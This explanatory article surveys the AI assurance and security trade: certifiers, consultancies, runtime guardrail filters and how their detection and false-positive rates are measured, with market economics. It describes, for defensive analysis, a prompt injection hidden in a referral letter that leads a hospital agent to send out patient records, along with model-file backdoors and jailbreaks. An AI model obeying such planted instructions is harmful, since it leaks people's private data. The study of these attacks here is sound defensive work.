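# Security vendors, consultancies and third-party assurance in AI safety

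## Who stands between AI companies and the people who rely on them

Third-party assurance of artificial intelligence means examining AI systems, and the companies that make or run them, for the benefit of people who cannot do so themselves. It is part of a larger trade of intermediaries. Some firms sell software that protects AI systems from attack. Others advise companies on managing AI, or test, audit or certify it, or insure against its failures. Most took their methods from older fields, chiefly computer security, accounting and product certification. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

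### A hospital buys an agent

A hospital that wants an AI agent to take its patients' phone calls can already buy one. An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) describes one such product, Amazon Connect Health, which responds to patients round the clock and passes a call to staff when a person has to step in. One health system that uses it, with 3.2 million patient interactions a year, saves a minute a call and has moved 630 hours of labour a week from verifying patients to helping them directly.

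The hospital cannot inspect what it is buying. It did not train the model, it usually has no right to see the vendor's internal test results, and few hospitals employ anyone who could interpret them. A week's trial would show whether the agent is polite and books appointments correctly, but it would probably miss an error that occurs once in 50,000 calls. At 3.2 million calls a year, that error would affect about sixty patients a year.

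So the vendor offers other grounds for confidence: a security product that screens the agent's inputs and outputs, a consultancy's favourable review of the vendor's procedures, and a certificate. Real buyers cite such assurances. University Hospitals (2025), a health system in Ohio, announced that the agents it was adopting from Hippocratic AI had gone through a "rigorous safety certification process". That phrase doesn't identify the certifier or the standard used.

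The hospital here is a *relying party*, someone who acts on a claim about an AI system without being able to check it. So are its patients, regulator and insurer. The vendor is the *assessed company*, and an *assessor* is any outside party that examines the system or the company and reports a conclusion. Patients are the most dependent. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned focus groups with 35 members of the public. Its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports that participants did not always want to understand the checking in depth and looked for shortcuts, such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. They also said they would not trust checks that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

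*Assurance* is a conclusion that an assessor reports after testing evidence against stated criteria. The security product may block attacks, and the hospital may be right to want it, but it isn't assurance by this definition because it doesn't come with an outsider's finding about the agent.

The consultancy's review is harder to classify. If the consultants helped the vendor design its procedures, they did *advisory work*, which is paid help in designing or running a client's systems and controls. If they then give a favourable opinion on those procedures, they are judging their own work. Some assessors refuse to advise. Griffin (2026), in *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*, describes URAC, a non-profit that assesses American health-care organisations, as independent, with "no consulting". Even there, the line between assessing and advising is not entirely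 clear, since the same presentation lists education for the teams URAC assesses. An assessment can also change a company without any advice. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that an outside evaluation prompted the firm RediMinds to write rules on its employees' use of unvetted AI tools.

The vendor's third offering, the certificate, records a *certification*, which is an assessor's statement that a system or an organisation meets a published standard. It matters a good deal which of the two was assessed. The Joint Commission, the best-known assessor of American hospitals, has launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI. According to *AI Governance in Health Care*, a briefing from the law firm Baker Donelson, the programme examines how a hospital governs its AI, not individual AI products. A hospital could therefore earn the certificate and learn little about the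 AI agent that answers its phones.

*Accreditation* means that a recognised body has confirmed that an assessor is itself competent and impartial. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper on developing the industry, defines the test as whether an organisation can certify, test or inspect "competently, impartially, and consistently". URAC, an American health care assessor, uses "accreditation" for its verdicts on companies, but by this definition they are certifications.

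*Independence* is freedom from interests or relationships that could bias the assessor's conclusion, and it comes in degrees. An outside certifier that the vendor chose and paid is more independent than the vendor's own testers, but less independent than one the vendor neither chose nor paid. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) holds that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. That is an overstatement, because outsiders also examine AI systems uninvited. But Brundage and colleagues find that most of these outsiders work from public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely yield enough detail for meaningful assurance. Assessors with more access generally get it on terms that the developer has negotiated.

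### Six kinds of intermediary

Security vendors sell software, which Gartner (2026), a market-research company, divides into application security, usage control (watching and limiting what employees do with AI tools), governance platforms, and gateways (checkpoints between a company and the AI models it calls). Advisory firms, which sell people's time, range from small consultancies to the large accounting networks, some of which also sell assurance.

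Accounting and certification firms issue formal opinions, such as SOC 2 reports on a service company's security controls and certificates of compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the chief executive of one such firm, Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the White House's AI accord and asks who audits the auditors.

Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test the models themselves, mostly those of the leading developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

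Owners of private standards write the criteria and either judge compliance themselves, as URAC does, or leave that to others. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, belongs to a company that also works in insurance. Insurers promise to pay when specified things go wrong.

| Intermediary | What it sells | Who pays it | Who relies on it | What it loses if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI security platform vendor | Software that finds, tests, filters or monitors AI systems | The company using the AI, or the maker of the product | The buyer, and people whose data the system holds | Renewals and reputation; contracts usually cap damages |
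| Advisory firm | Policies, controls, risk reviews, training | The company it advises | The client's managers, and outsiders if the client shows them the review | The client, and some reputation if the failure becomes public |
| Accounting or certification firm | A formal report or certificate | The assessed company | Customers, regulators, insurers | Reputation, possibly its licence or accreditation, sometimes a lawsuit |
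| Specialist evaluator | Tests of what a model or agent can do and how it behaves | AI developers, governments, donors | The developer, regulators, the public | Credibility |
| Owner of a private standard | Criteria, and a mark for those who meet them | Assessed companies, directly or through their assessors | Anyone who recognises the mark | The value of the mark |
| Insurer | A promise to pay for specified losses | The company that builds or uses the AI | The policyholder, and those it may harm | Its own money, up to the policy limit |

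Software, advice and insurance mainly serve the buyer who pays for them. The company being assessed pays for reports, certificates and marks, but other people rely on them. Those people aren't the assessor's customers, so they have no contract to cancel if the work is poor.

It is not obvious why a company would pay to be assessed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which built and tried out a framework for such assessments, concluded that companies currently lack incentives to go through one. In Britain, DSIT found that most users of assurance seek it to limit damage to their reputation. A company with that motive has much more reason to want a certificate that looks good than a rigorous assessment. Partnership on AI, the non-profit behind *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, still lists the source of "real demand" among its open questions. Its working group includes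 Microsoft and Adobe as well as assurance firms such as Eticas and Credo AI, so buyers and sellers of assurance are drawing up the plan together.

Insurers might give AI companies the motive they lack to seek out good assessors. An insurer that relies on a bad assessment can lose money, so it has reason to charge less to a company that a good assessor has examined. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* calls this logic compelling, but Armilla sells AI insurance. The discount makes sense only if assessed companies cause fewer losses, and AI insurance is too new to have much loss history to show whether they do.

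### Security and safety

*AI security* means protecting an AI system and its data from attackers. *AI safety* means preventing harm from the system itself, whether through its own errors, misuse or its operators losing control of it. It is a security failure if a caller tricks the hospital's agent into reading out another patient's record. If the agent wrongly tells a patient to double a dose, that is a safety failure, and a product built to detect attackers would miss it because no attacker was involved.

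The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) uses the official British definition of cyber security, which is the protection of internet-connected systems, their data and their services from "unauthorised access, harm, or misuse". The definition covers accidents only when someone fails to follow security procedures or is manipulated into a mistake. It doesn't seem to cover an agent that gives bad medical advice while everyone follows procedure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the leading AI developers to cover information security and three other categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, and social effects such as users becoming addicted to AI or getting its help to harm themselves.

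The two fields overlap, and agents widen the overlap. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries them out. The attack is a security problem, but the harm comes through the agent's own actions. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit prompt injection or weak access controls. Model theft also concerns both fields, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards and use it for purposes the developer had blocked. Some defences help with both kinds of problem. For example, limiting which records an agent may open restrains both an intruder who has hijacked it and an agent that has gone wrong without an attacker.

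Sellers have an interest in letting buyers confuse security with safety. Hippocratic AI holds an e1 certificate from HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security in health care. *Hippocratic AI Secures HITRUST e1 Certification, Signaling Progress Toward Safer Healthcare Agents*, a trade blog post on TMCnet, presents the certificate as news about safety in its headline. The certificate is a reason to think that the company protects its data, but hardly any reason to think that its agent will give a patient the right dose.

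### How big the trade is

No single figure covers the whole trade, and the figures for its parts rest on definitions too different to add up.

The usual figure for security software is Gartner's, which puts worldwide spending on "securing AI" at $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* (Tarre, 2026) explains that this category covers tools that protect AI models, applications and internal use, but not security products that merely use AI. Software Strategies Blog cites a Gartner figure of $48.5 billion for AI built into security products in 2026, compared with about $3 billion for securing AI, so a vendor that uses the wrong figure overstates its market about sixteenfold. Even the narrower category is loosely defined. Nearly half of the $2.8 billion, $1.37 billion, falls under "other", and another $275 million goes to governance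 platforms, much of whose work is record-keeping and compliance. Gartner also sells research to technology vendors, including those whose market it is measuring.

The UK government's 2026 cyber security study found 111 firms that explicitly offer security for AI systems as a product or service, up from 66 a year earlier. The count is based largely on what firms advertise online. It includes advisers, because the baseline study, DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis*, counts advisory and implementation support as part of the field. Only 32 of the 111 firms specialise in AI security, with an estimated £69.4 million in revenue and 417 full-time staff between them. The UK cyber security industry as a whole has revenue of £14.7 billion.

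The closest thing to a census of AI assurance is DSIT's November 2024 estimate that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly what firms produce minus what they buy in). The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) gives £11.8 billion for the country's whole AI sector, though some companies must appear in both totals. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, by Frontier Economics, the consultancy that made the assurance estimate, projects £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continues at about its recent rate. The UK government's roadmap gives £18.8 billion for the same year if barriers to AI adoption come down. Both forecasts come from work for a ministry that wants the industry to grow, and the threefold gap between them shows how uncertain the market's future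 size is.

"Assurance" in these figures also covers much more than an assessor's reported conclusion. DSIT sorts the products into two main groups: technical tools for assessing AI systems, and a mix of consulting, training and procedural help, much of it advisory. It found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK at the time. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms and 33 are businesses that adopt AI and do the work in-house, so almost half of the 524 build or use AI themselves. DSIT suspects that developers are the largest group because they can see inside the models, while outsiders struggle to get access. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the total. The figures leave out non-profits, among them some of the best-known evaluators.

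The UK government's roadmap repeats the figure of 524 and, citing the same research, also gives a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without reconciling the two. Part of the trouble is that the industry has not settled which services count as assurance. In 2024 interviews, providers told the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that there was no universally agreed definition. The roadmap gives no number for outside assessors, the firms that matter most to people who rely on AI companies, and describes them only as "a relatively small portion" of the market.

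## What AI security platforms do and how their protection is measured

An *AI security platform* is commercial software that finds, tests, filters or monitors the AI systems a company uses. Its best-known part is the *runtime filter*, which inspects an AI system's inputs and outputs and blocks any that look harmful. Vendors also sell these filters as guardrails or AI firewalls. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), an online directory, lists 17 of them, 12 of which are commercial or cloud services. A full platform also includes an inventory of the AI in use, scans of model files, automated attack tests, limits on what agents may do, and logs.

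### One message to a hospital's agent

Suppose a hospital's AI agent handles appointments by email. The agent receives a request to move an appointment, with a referral letter attached. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the letter that tells the agent to send other patients' records to an outside address. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) calls it a serious and growing threat.

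Inventory, file scanning and attack tests all happen before the message arrives. Inventory tools look for AI systems that the hospital's security staff may not know about. Radware's vendor guide, *AI Security Solutions*, calls this posture management and describes tools that map a company's AI pipeline. According to Agent Security Index, Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, includes a search for AI endpoints (the addresses at which software calls a model) in all its plans but charges extra for detecting attacks on them. A tool that searches one network will miss an agent that the radiology department rents from a supplier and reaches by another route, so the hospital won't know to protect it.

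Model-file scanners check for tampering. Some file formats can run hidden code when a program opens them, and someone who alters a model can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. AppSec Santa, a site that compares security tools, reports that HiddenLayer's scanner checks more than 35 formats for both problems. But a hospital that rents its agent usually doesn't receive the model's files. Even if the supplier has scanned them, the scan can't detect this attack, because it came in the letter.

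Platforms automate *red teaming*, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Cisco runs its own collection of attacks against models and publishes a ranking of how well the models resist. Such testing finds weaknesses. Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026) reports that BreachLock, a security-testing firm, found prompt injection problems in 28% of the AI applications it examined. But the test collection may contain nothing like the letter, and a model that resists an attack when tested alone may fail once the hospital has connected it to email and patient records.

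The runtime filter handles the message itself. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a testing firm's plan for comparing these products, describes the path it takes. The hospital's application gathers the message, the letter and any records it has looked up, and sends them to the filter instead of straight to the model. The filter checks them for injected instructions and for private data that shouldn't leave the hospital, then passes them to the model. The model's reply goes back through the filter, which checks it for leaked data, toxic content and malicious code before the application uses it.

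The filter may fail to recognise the instruction in the letter, or it may miss the letter because of how the hospital has set it up. Apache APISIX, open-source software that routes traffic between applications, can connect to the filter made by Lakera, one of the best-known vendors. An administrator can have the filter scan requests, replies or both, but by default any request that didn't come through APISIX's AI proxy passes unchecked. The choice of what to scan also affects accuracy. *SoK* (2025), an academic review of filters against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), found that the same detection model raised markedly fewer false alarms when it examined the request and reply together than when it examined only the request. Lakera's customers also choose whether a detection leads to blocking, redaction or only a warning, and a warning wouldn't stop the agent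 from obeying the letter.

If the filter misses an injected instruction, the outcome depends on what the agent is allowed to do. According to *AI Security*, by the security-testing firm SRLabs, such an instruction does damage only if the agent can read private data, takes in text from outsiders and can send data out. If the agent can open only the record of the patient whose appointment it is moving, and can't write to outside addresses, the attack fails even though nobody detected it. But loose limits are common. In the deployments SRLabs tested, the easiest way in was something ordinary, such as an account with more privileges than it needed. Even tight limits leave the agent the powers its job requires, so an injected instruction could still make it cancel appointments.

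*Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security*, from the product-testing company NSS Labs, calls for logs that show which decisions the system made, which policy triggered them, what data it accessed and which tools it used. Lakera offers activity logs, including blocked threats, as a way to "meet compliance requirements". If the filter missed the letter, it would not appear in a list of blocked threats, and a compliance report based on that list would look the same as if there had been no attack. Such a report is also not assurance, because no assessor has tested anything.

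### Detection rate, false positive rate and precision

Three numbers describe how well a filter works. The *detection rate* is the share of attacks it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. A tester can measure the detection rate on a collection of attacks and the false positive rate on a collection of harmless inputs, but precision also depends on how common attacks are in the traffic.

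When attacks are rare, even a filter with a high detection rate and a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alerts. For example, a filter might screen 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are hostile, with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would catch 95 attacks but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of its 10,094 alerts would be real, a precision of 0.9%. At one minute per alert, staff would need 168 hours to review each day's alerts. If the filter blocked flagged requests automatically, it would reject about 10,000 legitimate requests a day to stop 95 attacks.

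In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are attacks, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When attacks are rare, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *F* is tiny. Raising detection from 95% to 100% adds five real alerts a day and barely changes precision. Lowering the false positive rate changes it a great deal:

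| False positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

More frequent attacks have the same effect. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies this arithmetic to defences against deception, using an example of 100,000 interactions, 1% of which are attacks. A defence that stops 90% of the attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of the harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6%. Since few organisations know how often attackers target them, the paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible attack rates. It also notes that low precision can be acceptable when the interruption is minor and an attack would do great harm, as with a call back before a large money transfer. Similarly, a hospital could screen strictly when its agent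 is about to release records and loosely when someone asks about parking.

Published comparisons often use F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one score. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, uses it to give missed attacks and false alarms equal weight. But F1, like precision, depends on the mix of inputs. The filter in the example would have an F1 of 97% on a test set made up half of attacks, but only 1.9% on the million daily requests.

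### Choosing the threshold

Most filters give each input a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, which annoys users.

Reducing a detector's false alarms can sharply reduce the share of attacks it catches. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this trade-off for PIGuard, a freely available detector, on the data that tools return to an AI agent. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about three quarters of the planted attacks but also flagged a fifth of the harmless data. When the threshold was raised so that it flagged only 1% of the harmless data, it caught 2.1% of the attacks. PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a harmless message confirming a password update.

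Adjusting a filter's threshold does not fix errors that the filter makes with high confidence. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested them at every threshold on harmless text that touches on security, such as a question about how attacks work. No detector met their target of an F1 of at least 95% on ordinary test data and a false positive rate of at most 10% on this harder text. The best average result was a false positive rate of 22.6%. In one run of their strongest model, 32% of the harder harmless inputs scored 0.9 or above, well within the range of scores it gives real attacks.

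Vendors have a reason to prefer fewer alerts, because customers notice every false alarm but may never learn of a missed attack. When Lakera (2025) announced a new version of its filter, it called false positives a "credibility killer" for security tools and reported false-positive rates as low as 0.1–0.2% after tuning to each customer's data. It gave no detection rate for the tuned filter. Dropbox, a Lakera customer and investor, wrote in *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* that its product teams worried about delays and that it passed "interesting false positives" back to Lakera.

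During a sale, vendors probably face the opposite pressure, because buyers are likely to test products on a list of known attacks and count how many get through. A vendor does best commercially with a filter that catches famous attacks in the trial and raises few alerts afterwards. It has no commercial incentive at either stage to catch unfamiliar attacks in live traffic.

### Independent tests

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest independent comparison, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a filter vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. The paper compares specialised filters with general-purpose language models simply instructed to judge whether a text was harmful.

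The specialised filters did well on openly harmful requests. The test set had 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories, from weapons to self-harm, and 300 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a free model, detected 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, in about a fifth of a second per request. The best general-purpose models detected about as many harmful requests but took two to four times as long. The test left out borderline requests, which made it easier. At scale, the false positive rate matters most, but 300 harmless requests are too few to measure it precisely. A filter with a true false positive rate of 1% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

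Jailbreaks were much harder to detect accurately. Waibl and colleagues created 6,406 prompts by disguising 720 harmful and harmless requests with 13 techniques, then added three other collections. They report that Lakera Guard, on its default settings, had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised filters and 14.2% for general-purpose models, but the general-purpose models were far slower.

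Those false positive rates depend on a debatable choice by the testers, who wanted to measure harmful intent and so counted harmless requests inside jailbreak prompts as harmless. A vendor could fairly reply that ordinary customers don't disguise their questions this way, and that a company may want to block anyone who does. The 81.9% rate therefore doesn't predict how often Lakera Guard would block a hospital's patients, but it suggests that the filter reacts largely to a prompt's form, which is a weakness wherever innocent text looks like an attack.

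Liu's study covers attacks hidden in data that an agent reads, the case closest to the hospital's letter. It used two simulated workplaces. AgentDojo has office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench has customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. For each task, Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls without running a language model, which produced data that was certain to be harmless. Liu then repeated the replay with planted attacks to see which outputs they changed. Fifteen detectors screened the data from both replays.

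The detectors' false positive rates at default settings ranged from zero to over 90%. One from ProtectAI flagged 30% of the harmless outputs on AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks because an agent reads several outputs per task. The best detector, Horizon-Labs, would have stopped none. With every threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it caught 82% of the attacks on AgentDojo and all of those on τ-bench. Good filters for agents therefore exist, but a high rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of rank on another. Prismor, for example, caught 72% of attacks on AgentDojo and 15% on τ-bench.

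PIGuard is the clearest example of a detector scoring well on a test that resembles its training data. It came first on BIPIA, a widely used set of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, with 95.1% detection at 1% false positives. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* had also used BIPIA tasks, and according to Liu it concluded that PIGuard detects hidden attacks effectively. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These did not include the attacks in the test half, but the test attacks came from the same source and were hidden in the same kinds of document. Liu could find this overlap only because PIGuard's training data is public, and most of the other detectors' makers don't publish theirs.

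Training can also make a detector's false positive rate look lower than it is. Shire and Kim retrained their strongest detector with 419 extra harmless examples about security. Its false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on test examples written in the same style, but stayed at 31% on text from public collections. A vendor that tested only on harmless examples it wrote itself could therefore report in good faith that it had solved the problem.

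*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about LLM Guard, another existing filter. On a test set that mixed attacks with harmless prompts containing attack-like language, LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% at a 5% rate. All of these test sets are fixed, so they also overstate protection against attackers who adapt to a filter.

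### Vendors' own figures

Vendors' figures are usually better than these, and their comparisons tend to rank their own products first. Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* advertises a score of 97.7% on PINT, Lakera's own benchmark, and a false positive rate of 0.16%. NeuralTrust reports that it leads Amazon's filter by 18 percentage points on jailbreak detection, and Microsoft's by 59. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* ranks DKnownAI Guard, the product it was written to evaluate, above those of Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. It reports that DKnownAI Guard had a detection rate of 96.5% and passed 90.4% of harmless inputs. Flagging the other 9.6% would produce 96,000 false alerts a day in the example of a million daily requests.

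| Filter | Test | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Lakera | 97.7% (PINT score) | 0.16% |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard | Liu, BIPIA | 95.1% | 1% (fixed) |
| PIGuard | Liu, τ-bench | 52.7% | 1% (fixed) |
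| PIGuard | Liu, AgentDojo | 2.1% | 1% (fixed) |

The detection figures for Lakera Guard agree, but its false positive rates differ about five-hundredfold. Both rates could be accurate, because a filter can raise few false alarms on ordinary customer messages and a great many on harmless prompts designed to resemble attacks. PIGuard's detection rate, by contrast, depends on the test.

Lakera's *The leading security platform to secure your AI future* claims a false positive rate of 0.01% in live use and more than a million screened transactions per application per day, which would mean about a hundred false alarms per application each day. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, a buyer would need to test about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. Liu's test sets were much smaller, with 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

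Commercial test laboratories might supply better evidence than vendors do. SecureIQLab plans to test each product on its recommended default settings, using 24 attack scenarios and 8 false alarm scenarios, such as a staff training text that discusses prompt injection. Its security score counts logging as well as blocking. Blocking and logging an attack earns full marks, blocking it without logging earns 75%, and logging it without blocking earns 25%, so a product that logged every attack but blocked none would score 25%.

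Vendors can also choose which results to advertise. F5, a networking company, cites SecureIQLab tests in which adding its AI filter to its web firewall raised protection against attacks on language models from 19% to 97%. In its announcement, F5 gives a false positive result for the web firewall but none for the AI filter. NSS Labs withholds some of its test cases from vendors, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test.

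### Risks within reach of a filter, and beyond it

These products address some safety risks as well as security risks. Content filters reduce misuse by blocking requests for help with weapons or fraud, and they can stop a chatbot from giving a suicidal user instructions for self-harm. Some also check for factual errors. Agent Security Index describes Amazon's filter as including checks for statements that the source material doesn't support. Such a check might catch an agent that wrongly tells a patient to double a dose if the agent has read a record of the correct dose, but not if that record is wrong.

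A company's filter can't address other risks, because they arise outside that company's traffic. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the hospital's filter prevents misuse only through the hospital's own agent. Developers can put filters around their own models, as Anthropic does, but Waibl and colleagues left Anthropic's out because other companies can't install them in their own systems. A filter also has no influence over a developer's decisions, such as whether to release a model after worrying test results or how well to guard it against theft. SecureIQLab excludes model training from its tests. Waibl and colleagues took their main risk categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but dropped one, loss of control, as not applicable to filters.

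The industry's vocabulary can obscure this boundary. SecureIQLab says AI security aims to keep systems "aligned with organizational policies", while AI safety researchers use "aligned" for a model whose own goals match what people intend. A model could follow an organization's policies in every exchange the filter sees and still have goals that differ from what people intend.

Vendors reply that nobody should expect a filter to do everything. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls filters "an essential layer of defense" in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*. NSS Labs likewise advises combining products that cover each other's gaps, and Liu agrees that a detector should be used alongside other defences.

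A second layer adds less protection when it misses the same attacks as the first. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but filters miss many of the same attacks. In Liu's tests on BIPIA, every approach except PIGuard missed most of the injections that asked the AI for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, which was trained on similar data, caught 93% of them, the next best caught 39%, and the rest caught 20% or fewer. Adding a filter can also increase false alarms. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of requests can together block nearly 2%.

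Limits on an agent's access are a better second layer because they work even if the attack goes undetected. But they are harder to buy ready-made, because the hospital has to decide for itself which records its agent may open and whom it may write to. A filter's detection rate does not measure how good those decisions are.

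## How the AI security market works: hidden quality, acquisitions and bundling

A hospital comparing two runtime filters usually can't tell which will catch more attacks, because the results depend so much on the test. Economists have studied such markets since 1970, and their central result is that good products may not survive when buyers can't see quality. Many of the best-known specialists in AI security have survived only as parts of larger companies. Hidden quality is probably one reason, because a buyer who can't compare filters can still recognise a brand.

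### Lemons and certificates

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates the problem of hidden quality with used cars. A car's owner knows whether it is a bad car, or "lemon", but the buyer doesn't. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them.

Good filters can disappear from the market when buyers can't tell them from weak ones. Suppose a good filter is worth 100 to a buyer and a weak one 20, and half the filters on sale are good. Buyers will pay at most the average, 60. If a good filter costs 70 to make, its maker loses at least 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers realise that only weak filters remain and offer 20. A weak filter costs 15 to make, so its maker stays. Buyers can no longer get a good filter, even though it is worth 100 to them and would cost only 70 to make, but they don't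 overpay for the weak one. The good filter's maker would have stayed if buyers had believed that at least 62.5% of filters were good, because the average value would then have been at least 70.

Akerlof showed that a market can disappear. In his model, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. At any price *p*, owners offer only cars with a quality below *p*. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth only 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price, even though buyers value the cars more than their owners do.

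A certificate can bring the good filter back to the market, but only if certification costs much more for a weak filter than for a good one. A certified good filter sells for 100, which leaves its maker 30 after production costs, so the maker will spend at most 30 on certification. The maker of a weak filter earns 5 without a certificate and would earn 85 with one, because its filter would also sell for 100. Certification therefore has to cost that maker at least 80 to deter it. These costs include engineering time and failed attempts as well as the certifier's fee. A flat fee can't separate the two makers, because the weak filter's maker would also pay any fee the good filter's maker can afford. The difference in cost has to come from an examination that is much harder for a weak product to pass.

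Certificates are one of several remedies that develop in markets with hidden quality, along with guarantees and brand names. Akerlof warned that such private institutions can produce "concentrations of power - with ill consequences of their own".

### Sellers may not know either

The lemons argument assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist who wrote on the economics of security, thought the argument fitted information security well. Grigg (2008) disagrees in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, arguing that the maker of a security product may know no more than the buyer about whether it works.

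Grigg's example is a burglar alarm. Its owner can check that it beeps, but can't check that it prevents burglaries. A burglar hired for a test may not be competent, honest or typical, and real burglars look for whatever the test left out. On paper, the value of a security product is easy to calculate. If an attack would cost *C* and has a probability *p* of happening in a year, a product that cuts the probability by a fraction *s* and the cost by a fraction *S* saves

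*Cp*(*S* + *s* − *sS*).

If a company has a 10% chance each year of losing $1 million, a product that halves the chance and cuts the loss by a fifth is worth $60,000 a year. But nobody knows how much a product reduces the chance or the size of a loss, and attackers change both reductions by adapting. Grigg calls a product sold under these conditions a silver bullet.

Buyers may choose whatever protects them from blame. After a breach, competitors point to whatever protection the victim lacked, and the bad publicity can cost more than the breach. Grigg argues that companies therefore end up buying the same set of products, which they call best practice. Adding a product to the set is expensive because every company then has to buy it, and dropping one is risky even if it provides little protection.

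Anderson's own complaint was about incentives. Grigg quotes him as writing that managers often buy products they know to be defective from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired when things go wrong. More information wouldn't fix this, because the manager who picks a hospital's filter isn't the patient whose records leak, and may be better off choosing a well-known supplier even if its filter is worse.

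AI filters seem to fall between the two accounts. A vendor hears about its false alarms but may never learn of a missed attack. The detector PIGuard led one benchmark but caught 2.1% of the attacks on another, which may have surprised its makers. Security managers know little more than vendors do. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites a survey in which nearly every company gave its controls the same effectiveness rating, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely between companies.

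The remedy depends on which account is right. If vendors know how good their products are, a guarantee or a duty to disclose would reveal what they know. If they don't, someone has to test the products to find out.

### Seals that bad sites could buy

Website seals offer some of the best evidence on cheap certificates. In the 2000s many sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private certifier, to reassure visitors about their privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million of the most visited sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a unique email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the programs each site offered to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without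 one.

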